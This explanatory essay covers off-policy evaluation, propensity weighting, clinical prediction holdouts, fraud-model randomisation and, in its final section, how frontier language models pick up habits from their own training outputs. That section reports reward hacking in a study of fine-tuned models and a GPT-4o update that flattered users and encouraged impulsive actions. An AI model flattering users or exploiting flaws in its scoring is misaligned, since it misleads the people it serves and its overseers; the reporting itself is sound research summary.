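The general formula estimates the average result $V$ of a new decision rule $\pi$ from $n$ logged decisions:

$$\hat V_{\text{IPW}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\mathbf{1}\{\pi(x_i)=a_i\}}{p_i}\, r_i$$

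Here $x_i$ stands for the facts of the case, $a_i$ for the logged action, $r_i$ for its result and $p_i$ for its propensity. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the new rule would have taken the logged action and 0 otherwise. This works because each case adds, on average, the result the new rule would have produced. If the old system had probability $p$ of choosing the new rule's action, and that action's result is $r$, the case adds $r/p$ to the sum with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise, which averages to $p \times r/p = r$.

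The cancellation requires $p$ to be above zero. This is the overlap condition: every action of interest must have had some chance in every kind of case. A small chance is enough to remove the bias, but it makes the estimate noisy. For an item with a click rate of $r$, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{r/p - r^2}{n}}$$

With a true click rate of 15% and 1,000 visits, the noise grows quickly as the propensity falls.

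| Propensity | Expected clicks in the log | Weight of each click | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 135 | 1.1 | 1.2 points |
| 50% | 75 | 2 | 1.7 points |
| 10% | 15 | 10 | 3.8 points |
| 1% | 1.5 | 100 | 12.2 points |
| 0.1% | 0.15 | 1,000 | 38.7 points |

When an item has only a 0.1% chance of being shown, the log will usually contain no clicks on it, and a single click would give an estimated click rate of 100%. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) therefore treats the probabilities as something to choose in advance, balancing the accuracy of later estimates against the experience of current users.

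### Adding a prediction

Analysts can reduce the noise by predicting each result and using the weights only to correct the prediction's errors. This is the doubly robust estimate, in which $\hat r(x,a)$ is the predicted result of action $a$ in case $x$:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat r(x_i,\pi(x_i)) + \frac{\mathbf{1}\{\pi(x_i)=a_i\}}{p_i}\bigl(r_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)\bigr)\right]$$

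For the site that showed B on 10% of its 1,000 visits, a model might predict a 12% click rate for B. At that rate, the 100 showings would have produced 12 clicks, but they produced 15. Dividing the 3 extra clicks by 0.1 gives 30 extra clicks per 1,000 visits, which raises the estimate from 12% to 15%.

The estimate is right on average if either the propensities or the predictions are right. It failed at Monedo, the Spanish lender, because both the propensities and the predictions had to be extrapolated from approved loans. The estimate removes more noise when results are more predictable. Even with a perfect estimate of B's click rate, the standard error in the table's 10% row falls only from 3.8 to 3.6 points, because nobody can predict individual clicks well.

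### Checking the estimates against live traffic

Ads on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, needed a minimum score to appear above the search results. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) randomised this minimum by multiplying it, for each page, by a random number that averaged 1 and usually fell between about 0.5 and 1.7. They collected data on 22 million pages over five weeks.

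They then weighted each page to estimate what would have happened under other thresholds. The weight is the probability density of the page's random multiplier under the new setting divided by its density under the old one. If the new thresholds are 18% lower on average, a page with a multiplier of 0.8 counts as 1.19 pages and one with a multiplier of 1.2 counts as 0.49.

The estimates for ads shown, clicks and revenue closely matched the results from a second slice of traffic, where thresholds were actually lowered by about 18%. The randomisation slightly increased the number of ads per page but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue. This is strong evidence that weighting can work in a large commercial system at little cost in revenue. But the estimates became much less certain for thresholds outside the range the system had tried. They also left out slower reactions, such as users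 learning to ignore ads, because the system assigned individual pages rather than people to the experiment.

For ten days in November 2009, Yahoo collected an even simpler log by showing some visitors to its front page an article chosen at random from a pool of about 20. This produced about 40 million records. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, replayed this log to test other ways of choosing articles. They kept a record if the algorithm being tested picked the article the visitor had seen, and discarded it otherwise. The remaining records needed no weights because every article had the same propensity. The policing repair also discards records to correct an imbalance.

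The replayed click rates were very close to those from live traffic, both for individual articles and for each day overall. But with 20 articles, the method discards 95% of the log, leaving about 2 million records.

Yahoo also had business rules that the log did not record, such as forcing an article onto the page at certain times. Li and colleagues found that these rules changed the ratio between replayed and live click rates from day to day, but by similar amounts for different algorithms. When they plotted one algorithm's daily ratios against another's, the slope was 1.02 for two simple algorithms and 1.11 when one was more personalised. The replay was therefore better at comparing algorithms than at predicting their click rates, though a discrepancy of 11% could still hide a small difference between algorithms.

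### Learning continuously from the log at MSN

Microsoft's system used its log to retrain as well as to test. MSN chose the top article at random on 33% of visits and followed the current model on the rest. With 30 articles to choose from, each would have had at least a 1.1% chance of being chosen. Editors had already selected the articles, which limited the harm a random choice could do.

In live A/B tests, clicks were more than 25% higher than with the editors' ordering in one part of the homepage, and 5.3% higher in another part with ten times the traffic. But the editors' ordering was neither personalised nor updated by a model, so the comparison does not show how much the logged probabilities contributed.

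Retraining itself mattered. Based on estimates from the log, a model trained on the first day's data and left unchanged got 73% as many clicks on the second day as a model trained on the second day's data. On the third day, it got 46% as many as a model trained on that day's data.

The log also reduced the data needed for testing, because one record can help evaluate every rule that would have made the same choice, while an A/B test needs new visitors for each rule. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that evaluating a billion rules takes about as much data as 21 A/B tests. Complex, a media company with only about 35,000 recorded events a day, used its log to find better settings without further live experiments.

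### Correcting for position in search results

In a ranked list, the important probability is often the chance that someone looks at a result, which depends on its position. In the earlier example of a video site, clip A got 100 clicks in first place and clip B got 60 in fifth, where only 30% of visitors saw it. Dividing each count by the chance of being seen gives 100 for A and 200 for B. A model trained on the corrected clicks would move B to the top, whereas ordinary retraining on the raw clicks would keep A there.

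In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) corrected for the effect of position on clicks in a working search engine for scientific articles. To measure this effect, they spent seven days swapping the top result with one from a random position in the first 21. The drop in the former top result's click rate showed how much less attention each position received. The lowest positions got about 12% as much attention as the top one, so they weighted a click there about eight times as heavily as a click at the top.

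They trained one ranking model with these weights and another without them, using 21 days of ordinary clicks. To compare two rankings live, they mixed results from both on the same page and recorded which ranking's results got more clicks. The weighted model won 95 searches, lost 60 and tied 102 against the unweighted one. It also beat the engine's hand-tuned ranking, with 87 wins, 48 losses and 83 ties. The first comparison is especially useful because the two models differed only in whether their training corrected for position.

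In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, the weighted model kept improving with more clicks, while the unweighted one barely improved. Rough probabilities were still useful, provided they did not understate the chance that people saw low-ranked results, which would give a few clicks far too much weight.

### When nobody logged the probabilities

YouTube's log combined choices from several recommenders, many of which the team building a new model did not control. Some always chose the same videos for the same user, so their propensities would have been 0 or 1. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) instead trained part of a neural network to estimate how often this mixture of systems would choose each video for a given user. In training, they weighted each logged choice by the new model's probability of choosing that video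 divided by this estimate.

Estimating propensities after the fact requires an extra assumption. If one system always picks video X for a certain kind of user and another always picks Y, the combined log resembles a random choice between them. The comparison is fair only if the users each system served would have responded alike to the same video.

In a live test, the correction nearly tripled the share of suggestions from outside the old model's most frequent choices. People watched 0.53% more videos, but their total viewing time did not change significantly. The correction clearly made the new model less likely to copy the old one, but the evidence that viewers benefited is weak.

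A later version accounted for YouTube showing many videos at once, and viewing time rose by 0.85%. Chen and colleagues also had to cap the weights at about 20. Raising the cap to about 148 reduced viewing time by 0.52%, probably because the model learned too much from a few lucky choices. In a separate test of exploration, adding data from 5% of users to the training set raised viewing time by 0.07%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that these gains cannot simply be added together, because each improved version became the baseline for the next test.

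Missing probabilities are still a problem. In *Beyond IPS* (2026), Malmir, Radwan and colleagues at Meta explain that large advertising systems typically don't log the probability of showing each ad, because auctions, filters and business rules all affect which ad appears. The team tested several substitutes for these probabilities on production traffic, using five candidate ranking models whose true click rates were known from A/B tests.

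Inverse-propensity weighting, with weights estimated by a classifier, picked the best candidate 24% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. A doubly robust estimate picked it 44% of the time, using click predictions from a model trained with extra weight on the kinds of ads the candidates would show. The test was hard because the candidates were nearly tied. The estimated gap between the top two was 0.15%, much smaller than the doubly robust estimates' average error of about 2%.

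Companies therefore usually use logs to narrow down the candidates and a live A/B test to make the final choice, according to *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026).

### Cases with no chance of selection

A fixed cutoff makes the propensity zero for everyone below it. The bank in the earlier example approved 600 applicants, of whom 540 repaid, and refused 400. If an analyst uses this log to estimate what share of the 1,000 applicants would repay if the bank approved everyone, the formula gives 54%. The true figure is 90%. The calculation produces no error message because the refused applicants add nothing to the sum.

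The weights should average about 1, but here they average 0.6, which shows that the log has no information about 40% of applicants. Bottou and colleagues use this gap to bound the repayment rate. If none of the refused applicants would repay, the rate is 54%, and if all of them would, it is 94%. Logging more loans under the same cutoff would not narrow that range. Malmir and colleagues prove a similar result for advertising, where enough data removes all the error except that due to ads the log barely covers.

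If the bank instead approves one in twenty of the 400 at random, it makes 20 more loans, and about 18 borrowers repay. Each of those 18 counts as 20, so the total is 540 + 360 = 900, or 90%. The standard error is about 8 points, so the bank would want several such rounds before relying on the estimate.

Logs from some fixed rules do show what would have happened under other choices. Microsoft's cloud service used to wait ten minutes before moving work off an unresponsive machine, so its records showed whether each machine would have recovered within any shorter time. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that a better rule would cut wasted time by 19%. Once the service starts moving work sooner, it no longer records whether those machines would have recovered later, and it needs exploration to find out.

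### Hidden reasons for a decision

If a computer makes a random draw and the organisation follows it, hidden facts about the case cannot bias the weights, because they had no influence on the draw. Bias becomes possible when something else also influences the decision. In the South African lending experiment, loan officers refused nearly half of the applicants whom the software had approved at random. The software's probabilities can correct estimates of the effect of being marked "approved", but they are not the probabilities of getting a loan.

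Estimated propensities are more vulnerable because they can account only for recorded facts. In an example Bottou and colleagues give from Bing, people clicked on the second ad 7.5% of the time when the system predicted many clicks for the first ad, and 6.2% when it predicted few. A strong first ad seemed to help the second. But when the researchers split the pages into those with high and low predicted click rates for the second ad, the pattern reversed in both groups. The likely explanation is that people who want to buy something click more on every ad. The researchers warn that another, unrecorded factor could reverse the result again.

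### Long sequences of choices

When a system makes several choices in a row, their probabilities multiply. Suppose a music service picks ten songs in a session and, each time, the old system had a 50% chance of picking the song that a new rule would pick. About one session in 1,024 will match the new rule throughout, and its weight will be 1,024. With a 10% chance per song, the weight of a matching session would be ten billion.

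Filling several places on one page causes the same difficulty. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016) describes banner ads that show several products. Multiplying the probabilities for each slot gives the propensity of the whole banner. With 20 products and five slots, a completely random banner has a propensity of about one in 1.9 million.

Chen and colleagues kept the weight for the current choice and ignored the weights for later ones, accepting some bias to reduce noise. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues kept several weights in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) and reported better results on a public music dataset. But they had to estimate both the old system's probabilities and how users would respond, and they did not test the method on live users.

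### Does logging break the loop?

Agarwal and colleagues write that their method breaks the biased feedback loop, but the method includes random choices as well as a log. If a system never explores, every action it takes has a propensity of 1, so dividing by the propensity leaves the data unchanged. For persistent gaps like the bank's, exploration supplies the missing data, and logging makes it possible to use that data correctly.

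Weighting can do more when every option already has some chance of being chosen. Chen and colleagues simulated ten items with rewards from 1 to 10 and a log in which the worst item appeared ten times as often as the best. A model trained without weights chose the best item 4.5% of the time, while one trained with weights learned in a single round to choose it always. By their formula for the unweighted model, repeated retraining on each new model's randomly sampled choices would also eventually favour the best item, but it would take about 28 rounds for the model to choose that item 90% of the time.

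Position effects are the main case where a system can correct itself with hardly any exploration, because some people scroll further than others. Even so, measuring the effect on the search engine took a week of random swaps, and the correction doesn't work for results that never appear in the list.

The live tests do not show what happens over many rounds of training. At YouTube, nearly all the data used to train the corrected model came from people using the uncorrected one, so the test did not show how the corrected model would perform after training mainly on data shaped by its own choices.

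## Does keeping some people outside the model's influence work?

Logged probabilities can correct for which options a system chose, but a hospital risk score can also change the outcome it predicts. If a doctor acts on a warning and prevents the event, the patient's record looks like that of someone who was never in danger. Hospitals can avoid this with a holdout population, a group of patients treated without the score, whose outcomes show what happens when it isn't used.

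### When a warning works too well

Suppose a health service looks after 1,000 patients with heart failure and 1,000 without. Without a risk score, 40% of the first group and 15% of the second have an emergency admission each year. The service then introduces a score and gives extra care to anyone whose predicted risk is above 30%. The extra care prevents three-quarters of these patients' admissions.

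| | Predicted risk with heart failure | Extra care? | Admissions with heart failure | Admissions without heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | – | No | 400 | 150 |
| Version 1 | 40% | Yes | 100 | 150 |
| Version 2 | 10% | No | 400 | 150 |
| Version 3 | 40% | Yes | 100 | 150 |

Version 1 prevents 300 admissions. Retraining on that year's records produces version 2, which predicts a 10% risk of admission for heart-failure patients and 15% for everyone else, so the extra care stops and the admissions return. If the service instead had 1,000 places and filled them by score, every place would go to the healthier group under version 2, and total admissions would rise from 250 to about 438.

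Liley, Emerson and colleagues proved in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) that this can happen more generally. In their model, a higher prediction always leads to more care and so to a lower recorded risk. If care responds weakly to the score, successive versions of the score settle on a value that includes the score's own effect, as in the readmission example earlier. If care responds strongly, the versions eventually swing between two values. A better method of fitting the model can make the deployed score less accurate.

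Retraining a score on patients whose treatment it influenced can also be worse than having no score. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives a deliberately exaggerated example using a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy that aspirin helps prevent. A group of women has a 60% risk under ordinary care, which falls to 2% when the score leads doctors to give them all aspirin. A score retrained on these outcomes then puts the risk for such women at 2%. Doctors who would have prescribed aspirin on their own judgement are reassured and don't, so the risk rises to perhaps 70%.

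### Accurate scores that do harm

The heart-failure score looks inaccurate after deployment because it works. It predicted a 40% admission rate, and only 10% of patients were admitted. Conversely, a harmful score can look accurate when doctors use it to decide whom not to treat. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a cancer centre that wants to spare dying patients the side effects of radiotherapy. The centre decides to treat only the patients whom a model expects to live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients who benefit most from it.

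Suppose half of patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. With slow-growing tumours, 60% survive six months with or without radiotherapy. With fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with radiotherapy and 20% without. The centre used to treat everyone, so the model predicts 60% and 40% survival, and the centre stops treating anyone whose prediction is below 50%. Out of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more now die within six months. Yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, so it seems better at ranking patients.

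Comparing predicted with actual survival would reveal a problem at first, because the model predicted 40% for a group in which only 20% now survive. Retraining removes this warning sign, because the second version predicts 20%, the centre continues to withhold treatment, and 20% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model's predicted rates are right both before and after deployment, its use has not changed anyone's chances. In this example, the second version passes that test only because the first had already lowered survival by leading the centre to withhold treatment.

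They therefore criticise US and European regulators for proposing to monitor medical models mainly by their predictive performance. In their numerical experiments, harmful models could keep or improve their AUC even when treatment effects were not unusually large. But the proofs cover only a simple case, in which a single yes-or-no characteristic decides who gets treatment and doctors previously treated everyone or no one.

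This kind of loop can get worse with each round of retraining. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* illustrates this with a patient who has severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The model predicts a 9% chance of survival, but the hospital requires at least 10% to connect someone to a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. The hospital refuses the treatment, and the patient dies. As the hospital refuses similar patients, their recorded survival falls, so the next model predicts a lower chance of survival for them.

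Liley and colleagues rely on mathematics, van Amsterdam and colleagues on mathematics and artificial data, and the intensive-care case is an illustration. None of this evidence comes from measuring a live hospital score before and after retraining. Together, it makes a strong case that the loop can occur but does not show how often it does.

### How many people to hold out

In the heart-failure example, suppose the service withholds the score for 100 randomly chosen patients from each group and retrains only on them. About 40 of the 100 heart-failure patients without scores are admitted, so version 2 still predicts about 40%, and the extra care continues for the other 900. Total admissions are about 280 a year, compared with an average of 400 when the score alternates between two values. Withholding the scores leads to about 30 admissions a year that the extra care would have prevented.

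If the service held out only 25 heart-failure patients, fewer would go without the extra care. But there would be a 15% chance that 30% or fewer of the 25 were admitted, and the service would then wrongly stop the extra care for everyone else. With 100 patients held out, that chance is about 2.5%.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues turn this trade-off into a formula. If the score covers $N$ people and the service holds out $n$ of them, the total cost is

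$$\ell(n) = k_1 n + k_2(n)\,(N-n)$$

Here $k_1$ is the average cost per person held out, and $k_2(n)$ is the cost per person scored by a model trained on $n$ held-out people. Costs can be counted in adverse events. A larger holdout makes the model more accurate, so $k_2(n)$ falls, but with diminishing returns.

Suppose 100,000 people are eligible. Compared with using a perfect score, holding people out causes 2 extra events per 100 people held out, and using a score trained on $n$ people causes $5/n$ extra events per person scored.

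| People held out | Extra events among them | Extra events among everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 495 | 515 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 195 | 245 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 95 | 195 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 45 | 245 |
| 20,000 | 400 | 20 | 420 |

When the event rate among people the model scores has the form $a/n$, where $n$ is the holdout size, the best holdout size is $\sqrt{aN/k_1}$, which here is 5,000. A population four times as large needs a holdout only twice as large, so the share of people who go without the score falls from 5% to 2.5%. Holding out too many people is safer than holding out too few, since a holdout 4,000 below the best size adds 320 events, while one 4,000 above it adds about 36.

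For the pre-eclampsia score, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues assumed an update every five years, with 400,000 pregnancies between updates. Using published rates and artificial patient data, they calculated a best holdout of 10,271 pregnancies, or 2.6%, with a 90% interval from 8,103 to 12,438. A second method gave 13,313. The expected totals were almost the same, at 8,172 and 8,164 cases of pre-eclampsia, so the exact size matters little near the optimum.

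The burden on each person can also be brief. In their design, the holdout comes from the period just before an update, so a woman would go without the score for one pregnancy rather than permanently.

They also compared the holdout with never updating the score and with retraining on everyone. In a simulation where patients' risks changed over time, both alternatives performed steadily worse, and retraining on everyone was much worse than never updating. The holdout kept performing well except for a brief decline each time patients went without scores. They proved that in a large enough population the holdout outperforms both alternatives, provided risks keep changing and a more accurate score prevents more events. If risks do not change, never updating the score is best.

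### Scotland's emergency-admission score

Since 2006, Public Health Scotland has calculated a score called SPARRA that predicts whether someone will need an emergency hospital admission within a year. Family doctors (GPs) can use it to plan care. Version 3 came into use in 2012–13 and covered most of the population. The team that built version 4 trained it on the records of 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018, when GPs could already see version 3 scores.

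In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) warn that version 3 may have become a victim of its own success, a phrase from the title of a 2019 paper by Lenert and colleagues. If GPs had used its warnings to prevent admissions, version 4 would underestimate the risk for those patients. There was no holdout to check this against. They write that because any GP could get access to version 3, nobody could observe how the health service would operate without it.

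They proposed showing GPs the higher of the two scores. If version 3 gives a patient a 60% risk and good care brings the recorded risk down to 30%, version 4 may estimate 30%, but the GP still sees 60%. Using the higher score made the predictions slightly less accurate on past records. Patients whose risk has fallen for other reasons also keep their old, higher scores, and this problem grows with time. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, several of whom also worked on SPARRA, say the approach does not work in general.

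On past records, version 4 was better than version 3. When each version listed the 50,000 people it ranked as most at risk, version 4's list included about 4,000 more who went on to have an emergency admission or die. But this comparison may overstate version 4's advantage, because whenever a GP acted on a version 3 warning and prevented an admission, the warning counted as a false alarm. Without a holdout, nobody can tell how much of the difference this explains.

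The SPARRA study also contains some evidence that frequent retraining is unnecessary. A model trained on data up to May 2014 showed no significant loss of accuracy over the next three years when the team gave it up-to-date patient information. Version 3 ran for a decade without retraining. The case for a holdout is weaker if a score needs replacing only once in ten years, though a holdout just before the replacement would still have helped.

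Such a holdout could have been small. About 9% of the records in the study ended in an emergency admission or death within a year, so withholding scores for 1% of the 4.8 million people would have included roughly 4,300 of these events. The harm to the people without scores would depend on how many admissions GPs prevent by using the score, which is unknown.

The Vallejos Group's *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*, a web page by the team that developed version 4, still describes holdouts only as a potential solution. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) likewise says that holdouts are not yet standard. All this work argues for using holdouts in medicine, but none of it reports results from one in a working health service.

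### Is it acceptable to withhold a score?

The most serious objection to holding patients out is that a doctor would deliberately go without useful information about a patient. Chislett and colleagues point out that held-out patients can still have every treatment and their doctors still use their own judgement. But they accept that the possible harm may be too great for some conditions, even if patients volunteer. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that holding no one out also causes harm, because everyone then gets a less accurate score. They find holdouts easiest to defend where a missed warning is not life-threatening, as with tooth decay.

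That reply is convincing only if the score helps patients and needs retraining. Many hospitals know how accurate a score is but not whether it improves care. A random holdout would also show whether it does, since the two groups differ only in whether their doctors see the score. The held-out patients would have lost nothing if the score turned out to be useless or harmful.

Consent is harder to resolve. Chislett and colleagues explain that UK law does not necessarily require consent to train a model on patients' records, and that doctors do not need consent to use a model's score. Withholding a score from some patients to benefit others may be ethically different from either. But volunteers are rarely typical of all patients, so a model trained only on them could be less accurate for everyone else.

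The model can also influence the care of held-out patients, because doctors who have seen hundreds of scores may learn which kinds of patients it scores as high-risk and treat held-out patients accordingly. In the heart-failure example, if doctors gave the extra care to just over a third of the held-out patients, the measured risk would fall below 30%, and under version 2, everyone else would stop getting that care. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that a lasting change in doctors' habits becomes part of ordinary care, which the score is meant to describe. That is reasonable if doctors keep those habits when scores are low, but low scores might lead them to stop.

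Choosing whole hospitals or regions at random would reduce leakage, because a doctor would then have scores for all patients or for none. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial of this kind, in which only some randomly chosen clinicians get the model, to test whether it helps patients. But care may differ from one area to the next, and a few hospitals may not represent the whole country.

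Rare events require much larger holdouts. A holdout of about 10,000 pregnancies would include roughly 240 cases of pre-eclampsia but, on average, only one case of a complication that affects one patient in 10,000. Collecting 240 cases of the rarer complication would mean holding out 2.4 million people.

### Why not just record the treatment?

If the heart-failure records showed who received the extra care, an analyst could try to estimate each patient's risk without that care. Van Amsterdam and colleagues favour models that predict outcomes under each possible treatment. But such a model needs data on both treated and untreated patients, and the records would contain no untreated heart-failure patients because version 1 assigned the care to all of them.

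Doctors usually have reasons for not treating a patient, so Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn against using patients who received a score but no treatment as a ready-made holdout. The score's influence is also difficult to record. A surgeon may not know how much it affected a decision to operate, and Chislett and colleagues say that most UK healthcare settings lack the digital systems to record such interventions.

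A hospital could instead fix in advance what doctors must do at each score, which would make the score's effect easier to model. But doctors would lose some discretion, and Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues note that UK law would then regulate the score as a medical device.

### Letting suspect payments through

The payment company Stripe has used a related method on live transactions. Its fraud model blocks risky payments, so the company never finds out which of them were genuine. Manapat explained in a 2015 talk, *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, that adding randomness to these decisions lets Stripe test its current model correctly and gives it unbiased data for training the next one. In *Train, Evaluate, Repeat* (2018), Senthil Nathan listed this as one of three major problems Stripe had solved in building its fraud detection.

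Suppose a processor handles 100,000 payments, and its model would block 1,000 of them. The processor lets through a random 5% of those, and of these 50 payments, 30 are fraudulent and 20 are genuine. Each represents 20 of the 1,000, so about 600 of them are fraudulent and 400 are genuine. If another 400 frauds turn up among the payments the model approved, the model identifies about 60% of all fraud.

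If the processor blocked every payment the model flagged, the only frauds in its recent records would be the 400 that the model missed. A new model trained on those records would have no recent examples of the fraud the old one was best at spotting, and might start approving it. Version 2 of the heart-failure score had the same flaw.

If the average payment is 100 dollars, the 30 frauds cost 3,000 dollars, or 3 cents for each of the 100,000 payments. In return, 20 genuine customers complete purchases that the model would have blocked. The processor can lower the cost by letting through a smaller share of the most suspicious payments and weighting them more heavily, but this makes the estimates noisier. Even with 5% let through, the estimate of 600 frauds has a standard error of about 70.

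In the slides, Manapat warns about small samples and about treating several payments by one person as independent. If the processor makes a new random draw for each attempt, a fraudster who tries a stolen card 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one payment through. The processor can prevent this by making one draw for the whole payment session. Manapat also advises planning for such tests before a model goes live.

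Stripe's problem is easier than a hospital's in two ways. Stripe chooses the probability of letting a payment through, and once a payment goes through, the model has no further influence on whether it was fraudulent. Stripe can also repay a victim of fraud, whereas a hospital cannot undo a preventable death.

### Holdouts on shared platforms

Chislett and colleagues suggest that a holdout may be trivial to set up on a social media platform that uses a model to predict clicks on adverts, since nobody's health is at stake. But held-out users share a catalogue with everyone else. If a platform turns off personalised recommendations for 1% of its users, they still see videos that the model made popular among the other 99%. The shared catalogue also undermines ordinary A/B tests of exploration.

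A holdout could have its own share of the videos, as each group did in Google's exploration test, but that share would have to be large enough to give the holdout's users a reasonable choice.

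## Have frontier language models already learned from the results of their own deployment?

A frontier language model, one of the most capable of its time, gets most of its knowledge from initial training on an enormous body of text. Developers then tune how it answers people, in stages called post-training. Records of what earlier versions wrote and how users reacted can enter the training data during these stages.

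### Two routes from one version to the next

The first route is users' reactions. People press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, add an emoji, or accept a piece of suggested code. Developers use these reactions to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Users can only rate the answers they get, just as a bank's records only show repayment for the loans it made.

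On the second route, a model's own answers become examples for its successor. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company, which makes ChatGPT, first trains each update on ideal responses written by people or by existing models. If the existing model overuses a phrase, its successor may learn the phrase as part of a good answer, even if no user ever saw or rated it. (Model-written text can also enter the initial training data through the web, which the next section covers.)

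### ChatGPT's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of a habit that may have spread by the second route. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the chatbot was overfamiliar. A safety researcher had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" and asked colleagues to include the words in their investigation of the complaints. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared in metaphors and seemed harmless.

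They became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where they were concentrated. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and one option, Nerdy, added a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

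The prompt explains some of the difference, but training also contributed. OpenAI compared answers that used creature words with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin". If these words had no effect on the reward, that would have happened in about half of the datasets.

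OpenAI applied this reward only with the Nerdy prompt. But as creature words became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the prompt. For example, if the share of Nerdy answers mentioning a goblin tripled from 2% to 6%, the share of other answers mentioning one might triple from 0.02% to 0.06%. Creature words stayed much rarer in the other answers, but there were so many of those answers that they contained a third of all goblin mentions.

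OpenAI describes the rest as a feedback loop. The reward favoured a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contained creature words, and the model wrote such answers more often. OpenAI then used model-written answers as fine-tuning examples, which made the words even more likely. When staff searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, they found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. They also found mentions of frogs, but most of those were legitimate.

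GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 did.

| Fix | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Retire the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026 | Creature words fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Remove the reward that favoured creature words | Should make them less likely in later models, but OpenAI gives no figures |
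| Filter examples with creature words out of the training data | Same as above |
| Tell GPT-5.5 not to mention creatures in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | OpenAI gives no figures |

The first and last fixes changed the model's instructions but not its training. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the Codex instruction appeared twice in the prompt and banned mentions of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

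OpenAI did not measure how much the reused answers added to the reward's effect. The reward had already spread the habit to answers given without the Nerdy prompt, so GPT-5.5 might have picked up some of it even if its fine-tuning examples had contained no creature words. To separate the two causes, OpenAI would have to train two copies of the model that differed only in whether those examples contained creature words.

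According to OpenAI, a model wrote the reused answers during training, so the loop also needed no users. The case is good evidence that a habit can get into a successor's training data. Although people noticed the problem through deployment, the case is not evidence that a model learned from the results of its deployment.

### How a habit escapes its prompt

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied the same kind of spread under controlled conditions. They fine-tuned small open models on answers that always included the word "goblin", using a different system prompt for each training run, then counted how often the models used the word under other prompts. Models trained with "You are a helpful assistant" used it widely under other prompts. Models trained with some other prompts used it mostly under the prompt they were trained with.

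They repeated this with three other behaviours, training 120 models in all. Before fine-tuning, they also measured how far each prompt shifted a model's internal activity from its default state. Habits learned under prompts that caused smaller shifts generally spread further. The correlation between the size of the shift and how confined the habit stayed was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

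Earlier training could make a later habit spread further. In one experiment, the researchers first trained a model to give its default answers under a playful prompt, then taught it a habit under that prompt. They measured how much more often the habit appeared under the playful prompt than under others, on average. The first stage reduced this gap from 61.9 to 51.3 percentage points for goblins, and from 26.0 to 5.6 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Post-training often has several stages, so the effects of a personality reward that stay contained in one version of a model might spread in the next.

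Penalising changes to the model's answers under a reference prompt could limit the spread. Zhao and colleagues tested this penalty on reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. It cut the rate of reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% and kept the gains in accuracy. But the penalty would not remove a habit from old answers that a developer later reused as examples.

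### The update that users liked too much

The first route, through users' reactions, had led to a more serious problem a year earlier. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

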